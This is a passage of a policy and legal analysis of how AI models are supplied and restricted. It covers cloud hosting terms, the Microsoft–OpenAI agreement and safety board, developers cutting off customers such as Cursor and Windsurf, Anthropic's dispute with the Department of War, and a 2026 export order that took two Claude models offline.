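Suppose the hospital has paid $200,000 for Claude on Bedrock over the past 12 months, and an error in a discharge letter costs it $2 million. Anthropic supplies the model "as is" and makes the customer responsible for checking its answers. Even if the hospital showed that Anthropic was at fault, the terms would, as far as the law allows, limit its damages to the $200,000 in fees it paid over those 12 months and exclude lost profits.

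Copyright claims have no such limit. If a publisher sues the hospital because Claude reproduced protected text, Anthropic must defend the case and pay any judgment, unless the claim arises from something like the hospital's own changes to the text. In return, if the hospital breaks the usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic as a result, the hospital must defend Anthropic, also without a limit.

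AWS makes a comparable promise on copyright. Its list of covered services includes Amazon's own models, such as Nova, but not Claude. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform. A hospital whose service fails may therefore have to find out which company's part failed before it knows whom to sue.

AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function of a service, except where it loses licence rights. The hospital therefore could not rely on having a year to replace a model if Anthropic withdrew it.

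### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and also builds them into its own products. Under the amended agreement the companies announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, though they still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.

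Under the previous terms, Microsoft had exclusive access until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work (index.vn). OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies put that exclusivity in question before anyone could claim to have built AGI. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon (Quartz, 2026). It never did (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and the April amendment removed the grounds for the dispute.

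The amendment also removed AGI as a trigger. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reports that the AGI clause is gone, but describes it as a right for Microsoft to terminate the agreement, which does not match index.vn's account. Microsoft's licence now ends on a set date. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, by heise online's figure, until 2030, regardless of its technological progress, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. The payments will stop earlier if they reach an agreed total. In return, Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, and it keeps its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

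A date is much easier for both companies to apply than AGI, because AGI has no agreed test and billions of dollars would have depended on it. But a date is unrelated to safety, and none of the reported changes gave OpenAI a right to withhold a model from Microsoft because it considered the model dangerous. The companies had created a separate body for that kind of decision.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

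In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures of a joint Deployment Safety Board, according to Microsoft's submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company used it further downstream. The review included a search for abilities that nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft cited GPT-4 as one of several models that had gone through this review.

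In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Microsoft ran the test through its search engine, Bing, and did not tell people which model they were using. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the *New Yorker* report.

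Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, so their report is hard to dismiss. But Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations when an earlier account of the test appeared. Farrow and Marantz's report and Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could both be true, because the review could have taken place after the Indian test and before the public launch in March 2023.

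### What a joint veto needs

If the report is right, the board could express a view but could not stop Microsoft. Part of the problem may have been the definition of what required a review. Microsoft described reviews before a "first release or downstream deployment", and a company in a hurry could argue that a quiet trial in one country is neither. A binding rule would have to cover any use by people outside the two companies, however few. It would also have to treat silence or deadlock as a refusal, since otherwise the partner with the servers can carry on while the board deliberates.

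Microsoft evidently had a working copy of GPT-4 before the board had cleared it, so better wording would not have been enough. OpenAI could have kept the weights until the board approved, or delivered them encrypted and released the key afterwards. Either method would have put a practical obstacle in the way of early deployment instead of relying on a promise. However, Microsoft's engineers could not have prepared or tested the model on their own systems in the meantime, so the companies would have needed a sealed environment for that work.

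To enforce a veto, a developer also has to find out about breaches. OpenAI has no access to the models that Azure hosts, so it might not notice if Microsoft offered one to the public under another name. It would need regular records of which models run where, or an outside auditor who can inspect them. The records don't need to include customers' prompts.

The weaker partner also needs a penalty it can impose without doing itself too much harm. OpenAI could threaten to withhold its next model, but this would have been risky while it depended on Microsoft's cloud. The threat is more credible now that OpenAI can sell through other clouds, at least if the licence does not require it to hand over every new model until 2032.

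Claude in Foundry, when it runs on Azure's machines, comes closer to a working joint veto, although nobody designed it as one. Anthropic operates the service, so Microsoft cannot offer a new Claude model there until Anthropic deploys it. Microsoft can also keep a model from running there, because it owns the machines. Either company can refuse by doing nothing. But Microsoft's physical control means that if it were determined to copy the weights, it would have to overcome only whatever security Anthropic has put around them.

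The Deployment Safety Board is also limited because OpenAI now sells through other clouds. AWS offers OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI does not bind AWS. To apply the board's decisions to every host, OpenAI would have to write them into its contract with each one or delay delivery to all of them until the board has decided.

### Should the host or the developer refuse?

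The argument for the host is that it knows the customer. AWS has the hospital's billing details and can see which other models it uses, and on Bedrock only AWS can read the flagged prompts. If Claude refuses a request and the same account then sends it to an OpenAI model, AWS could link the two requests, while Anthropic and OpenAI would each see at most one of them. The host can also block an account immediately, without persuading another company to do it.

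A host sells dozens of models that it did not train, and may not recognise a dangerous request. A question about a particular enzyme could be routine when put to one model but alarming when put to another that can plan a whole experiment. The developer has tested the model and studied the jailbreaks that work on it, so it is better placed to decide whether to restrict the model to selected partners or withhold one of its functions from everyone.

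Commercial interest does not clearly favour either company. Both would lose revenue by refusing the hospital. AWS also has a reason to be strict with other developers' customers, because its own Nova models compete with the models it hosts. A developer might be equally strict with a customer building a rival product, and Anthropic's terms for Bedrock expressly forbid that use.

A sensible division would let the developer decide which models and functions are too dangerous for general sale, and the host decide which customers to exclude. This is roughly how Bedrock works. It is weak against a customer who looks harmless to every host. Suppose somebody splits a plan for a cyberattack into small programming tasks and divides them among Claude on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. AWS and Google would each see only the tasks sent to them. Anthropic could probably recognise the plan if it saw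 every task, but it can read only those that pass through Foundry. AWS could help without handing over any prompts, because its terms already allow it to tell a developer how a customer uses the developer's model.

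## Developers that cut off or refuse a customer

A developer may also refuse a customer whose prompts look harmless, because it distrusts the customer's owner or objects to what the customer plans to do. Both kinds of refusal led to public disputes in 2026. OpenAI gave notice to the maker of a popular coding tool after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. Anthropic lost the US Department of War as a customer because it would not give up two limits on military use.

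### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

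OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and cited two of Musk's other companies. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by training its own models on the output of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. OpenAI added that it had to be more careful with Astra, its next model, as AI became more capable.

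Cursor committed neither breach, and OpenAI praised the Cursor team, with which it had worked for nearly four years. The contract's trigger was easy to check because it depended only on whether SpaceX had bought the company. Once the trigger was met, OpenAI decided what to do based on its own opinion of the new owner.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, though Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Cursor kept the existing models in the meantime, but OpenAI would not give it any new ones. These terms make sense if OpenAI was mainly worried about what people could do with Astra, but they do little to prevent distillation, because a company that wanted to copy the existing models would have had eleven weeks to do it.

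Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also played down the damage, saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

Even after the cut-off, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor at standard prices with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying account, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). International Business Times Australia mentions a further route through Azure or Amazon Bedrock. But a personal key worked only in Cursor's chat and not in the feature that completes code as the programmer types, according to *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your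 Coding Tool* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-generated article that cites Cursor's documentation.

A programmer who uses a personal key is OpenAI's direct customer, and OpenAI can suspend that one account without asking SpaceX. But the model's answers still appear inside software that SpaceX owns. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would collect those answers to train Grok, it needed safeguards for this route too, and it announced none in its notice.

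On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their outputs can be used, and credited technical progress by both companies. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

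Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI solved its problem with SpaceX or decided to live with it. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX may have hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. The contract suggests another explanation, because it gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost that right. Giving notice in August preserved the right and let OpenAI negotiate for better terms until November. The notice may have been partly a bargaining move, even if the distrust was real.

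Nobody independent reviewed the decision. Cursor could have sued, but the contract apparently allowed OpenAI to cancel for any reason during the window, so a court would have had little to examine and Truell's only real option was to negotiate.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

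Anthropic acted on a report that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, but the deal fell through in July. Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf instead, and Claude returned to the product. If Anthropic had waited for a completed change of control, as OpenAI did with Cursor, Windsurf's users would have lost nothing. But if the sale to OpenAI had gone through quickly, waiting would have left Anthropic supplying its main competitor for a time.

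Anthropic does not refuse every tool that a rival owns. Engadget reported that when OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude, although Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, also owned xAI. Anthropic already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to TechCrunch. Anthropic may have had other reasons for treating the two tools differently, but a general policy on rivals doesn't explain it.

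### Anthropic's rule on foreign ownership

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in certain regions, including China, but companies based there could still get access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended this exclusion to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

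Suppose company A, in Shanghai, owns 60% of company B in Singapore, and B owns 70% of C, a private hospital in London. To calculate A's economic share of the hospital, we multiply the two stakes:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

A therefore has a claim to only 42% of the hospital's value, which is below the threshold. But A can outvote B's other shareholders, and B can outvote the hospital's other shareholders, so A can normally decide who runs the hospital.

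Anthropic's policy uses control as its general test and treats majority ownership as one case of control. The hospital would therefore lose Claude even if we multiply the stakes along the chain to count indirect ownership. Some press reports, including The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, treat the 50% threshold as the whole rule. On that reading, the hospital's access would depend on how Anthropic counts indirect stakes, which its announcement does not explain. The table shows how the rule seems to apply to some other chains if only A is in an unsupported region.

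| A's share of B | B's share of C | A's share of C by multiplication | Can C use Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | No, on either test |
| 60% | 70% | 42% | No, because A controls C through B |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | Probably, unless B controls C in some other way |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | Only if A does not control B, for example through special voting rights |

A pure ownership test would be easier to apply, since the customer would only have to add up its shareholders' stakes. But an owner could easily evade it by selling shares until it held less than 50% and keeping control by contract. The control test covers such arrangements, but somebody has to judge them, so the rule can be applied mechanically only in simple cases.

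Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the supported-regions policy part of every business customer's contract. A customer can therefore breach its contract because its shareholders sell, even if the company itself does nothing. Governments can review some company purchases on security grounds, but Anthropic's rule applies even if every government has approved the purchase.

Anthropic's main reason is that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. This is a serious concern, but ownership is only a rough guide to which companies are exposed to such pressure. A state can also put pressure on an American company with a factory and hundreds of employees in its territory, yet that company keeps its access. The London hospital loses Claude even if it only wants help with discharge letters. Anthropic would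 presumably answer that it cannot investigate every subsidiary's intentions, and that a broad rule is easier to apply and harder to evade.

### The Department of War's demand

Anthropic has been more willing to supply its own country's armed forces. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

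Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the later appeal ruling.

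The Department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted little that the Department wanted to do, but the two sides would still have had to agree on what the prohibitions covered. For example, if analysts wanted Claude to search the phone records of a million people for one spy, Anthropic might call this mass surveillance while the Department's lawyers called it a lawful, targeted search. Under Anthropic's terms, the Department could not decide alone which it was.

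The government did much more than cancel the contract. On 27 February President Donald Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

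This last measure would also affect contractors' work for other customers. An American hospital might treat soldiers under a contract with the Department and civilians under ordinary insurance, and use Claude to draft discharge letters for both. A ban on Claude in the Department's work would force the hospital to switch models for the soldiers' letters. A ban on all business with Anthropic would force it to switch for the civilians' letters too.

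### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because the Department had invoked two laws, Lawfare explained during a hearing in July. A federal trial court in California heard the challenge under Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

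The early rulings favored different sides. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), from Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao, denied Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the supply chain risk designation while the case continued. The judges agreed, however, that the case needed a quick decision. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

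On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract in good faith does not fit that description. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She also concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

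On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department. The 2018 law's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's claims that the Department had violated its rights to free speech and due process.

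Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, so the government cannot use that law to blacklist it, ABC News reports.

The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two decisions are compatible because they applied different laws. Anthropic's good faith protected it under the law that requires an adversary, but was irrelevant under the law that covers any person. A department that can choose between them will presumably use the law that covers any person.

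Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. If this counts as manipulation under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the definition could cover almost any frontier model the government might buy. A supplier's protection would then rest on the Secretary having to find that the risk is significant, that removal is necessary, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority gave him a good deal of discretion on these findings. It held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

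Ending the contract looks like an obvious less intrusive measure, but Claude could still have reached the Department's systems inside a contractor's software. That possibility helps explain an exclusion that also covers contractors' work for the Department, but not a ban on their unrelated business.

Judge Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions makes practical sense, because a buyer who knows the limits can plan around them or choose another supplier. The majority's best answer is that the Department feared Anthropic might later alter Claude to block functions that the Department believed its contract allowed. Even an openly stated limit can surprise the buyer if the two sides read it differently, as in the phone records example.

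For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

### Should a supplier be able to limit a government?

Anthropic's two limits need somewhat different defences. It can defend the limit on autonomous weapons on the grounds that it has tested the model and seen how it fails, much as an engine maker knows the temperature above which its engine becomes unsafe. A general who wants to use the model beyond its safe limits may be acting lawfully but making a mistake that kills people.

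That defence does not help much with mass surveillance, where the danger is that the model works well. The developer has to object on moral grounds and argue that the law is out of date. An "all lawful uses" term protects citizens only as well as existing law does, and legislators wrote much of that law before it was practical to read everyone's messages. A developer that waits for new legislation may find the surveillance already running.

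Opponents reply that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Trump made the point crudely, saying he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues it more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He objects that military operations become uncertain when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. A commander can't pause an operation to get the company's approval.

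Thayer also accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". So both sides allow Anthropic to refuse the contract altogether, but they disagree about whether it can take the contract and keep a veto over some of the uses.

The democratic objection to Anthropic's refusal is much stronger if the government has no alternative. If another developer can supply a comparable model without the limits, the refusal decides only what Anthropic sells, and the elected government can still do whatever the law allows. But a few companies would effectively be making military policy if every capable developer insisted on the same limits. The time needed to switch also matters. The Department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not have replaced it immediately.

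This dependence is a good reason for the Department to demand precise terms, a quick way to settle disagreements about them, and guaranteed supply during a long transition. It is a weaker reason to demand permission for every lawful use, because those protections would deal with most of the operational uncertainty. If the Department still finds the limits unacceptable, it can buy elsewhere. The democratic argument supports that choice, but it gives little support to punishing a supplier in its dealings with everyone else, which the California court found the government had done.

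### Safety or competition?

Critics suspect that developers cite safety when they want to hurt a rival. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument". OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, which would gain from a weaker Cursor.

When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it expressed concern about foreign military and intelligence services, but also that the excluded companies could use Claude to compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Kaplan's remark about Windsurf was about selling to a competitor, not about dangerous uses.

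The case against OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI pointed to a breach that Musk had admitted under oath, which is much stronger evidence than general unease about a rival. It also gave the maximum notice and let programmers keep using its models in Cursor with their own keys, which makes it less likely that it was trying to drive them to Codex. On the other hand, a developer that thought SpaceX was dangerous would want to be very sure of its safeguards before giving it Astra, yet OpenAI had agreed to provide the model within about three months.

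When a developer refuses a customer to prevent distillation, its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers may gain some of Claude's abilities without Claude's safeguards, which is a safety problem. The company also avoids much of the cost of developing those abilities and can then undercut Anthropic, which is a commercial problem. Either concern alone would lead a developer to try to prevent this, so the refusal by itself is weak evidence of whether the developer cares about safety or profit.

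The dispute with the Department of War is better evidence that refusals can come from conviction. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract and a good deal of business from defence contractors. Its stand may have impressed some civilian customers, but refusing the Department could not weaken a competitor, and other developers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

On this evidence, the Windsurf cut-off looks mainly commercial, while the ownership rule and the Cursor notice probably had both motives. OpenAI could make its own case easier to judge by publishing the protections it obtained from SpaceX, without the price. If SpaceX agreed not to train Grok on the outputs and to let an outside auditor check, that would answer the concern OpenAI raised in August. If SpaceX promised only to follow the terms of service, OpenAI has accepted the kind of assurance it said it could not trust.

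## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to refuse those customers, but in June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to cut off customers the company wanted to keep, including everyone who used its newest public model. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

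In April Anthropic had given Glasswing partners an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it also withheld from the public. Some commentators confuse this model with Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), for example, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April. The June order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026) quotes his order that, until further notice, the company apply for an individual licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models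 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for all customers late that evening.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with the department. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions.

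On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

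Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, as it had been before the order. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about extending access to the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

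### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Checking users' passports when they open an account would not have solved this, because many people can use Fable 5 through one business account. Suppose a Boston hospital uses Fable 5 in the tool that drafts its discharge letters. Anthropic sees requests from the hospital's account but can't tell whether an American nurse or a Canadian doctor typed them. If the hospital buys Fable through Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the requests at all. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,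 Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that their internal tools and automated agents might send a foreign employee's work to Fable without anyone choosing to. To keep Americans connected, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to sort its staff by nationality on a Friday evening.

Mythos 5 also went offline, even though it had few enough users to check one by one, probably because the partners employ foreigners. Lutnick's second letter supports this explanation, because it exempted the foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement. Until that letter, the order also locked out any foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect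 data on citizenship and nationality. Anthropic might therefore be able to comply more selectively with another such order.

Some observers think the government intended the complete shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and used export law because it was a quick way to do that. Officials had told Axios that they first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. That remark supports Transformer's reading, since an American criminal with a dangerous model threatens government computers as much as a foreign one. But the letter restricted only exports and transfers to foreign persons.

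### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports to protect national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Normally an exporter looks up its product on a list, checks the destination, and applies for a licence if the rules require one.

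The Biden administration wrote an export control list entry for the weights of advanced models. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule containing that entry, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce therefore used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first, and the requirement binds the company as soon as it is told.

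Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, since it covered every foreign person.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows a letter if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert a product to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817 of the Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert cited in the Miami Herald said the department had never used that power before.

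Section 744.22 fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to a hospital in London. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could reply that a Russian agency might open an account in Canada or Britain, but that risk exists with almost any online product, and accepting the argument would extend a rule about a few countries to every country.

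The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company shows an engineer from India a controlled chip design in California, for example, it is exporting the design to India. The rule does not treat lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so the order was slightly narrower than Anthropic's description, which referred to all foreign nationals.

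### Is sending a prompt an export?

All of this assumes that Anthropic exports something when a person abroad uses Fable. Whether it does depends on what the government means to control. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its outputs and any access to the running model as possible targets.

The weights are the easiest case, because showing them to a foreign engineer would probably count as a release. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's employees without affecting anyone at the hospital.

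The models' outputs are harder to classify. If Fable wrote a working attack on a computer system, that text might count as technology because it could be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not specify any such outputs or any controlled items they would help to make. He imposed the requirement on the models themselves, so it covered everything they might write, including discharge letters.

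The order therefore requires the broadest theory, which is that letting a foreigner send prompts to a model counts as exporting the model. The table shows how much depends on that theory.

| Person | Licence needed if using the model is an export? | Licence needed if only releasing the weights is an export? |
|---|---|---|
| American nurse in Boston | No | No |
| Canadian doctor in Boston, permanent US resident | No | No |
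| Canadian doctor in Boston on a temporary work visa | Yes | No |
| American doctor working from Paris | Yes, because of the destination | No |
| British doctor in London | Yes | No |
| Indian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco, on a work visa, who handles the weights | Yes | Yes |

BIS's past statements count against the broad theory. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website when the order came out. In 2016 BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

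Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, the copying technique at issue between OpenAI and SpaceX. If enough answers amount to a copy, giving access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points to a precedent in ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing a model's answers one. Distillation also takes an enormous number of requests, so it is a good reason to restrict accounts that query a model on that scale,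 but a poor reason to stop a doctor in London from using one to draft a letter.

The broad theory also makes it easier for Anthropic to claim an exemption. The regulations exempt software that its owner has already disseminated widely, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic. If giving people access to Fable releases it to them, Anthropic had already released it by 12 June to anyone who opened an account. There was no export if access does not count as release. The exemption would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

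On balance, Commerce could probably defend a control on the weights, while its authority over ordinary users looks doubtful.

### The Remote Access Security Act

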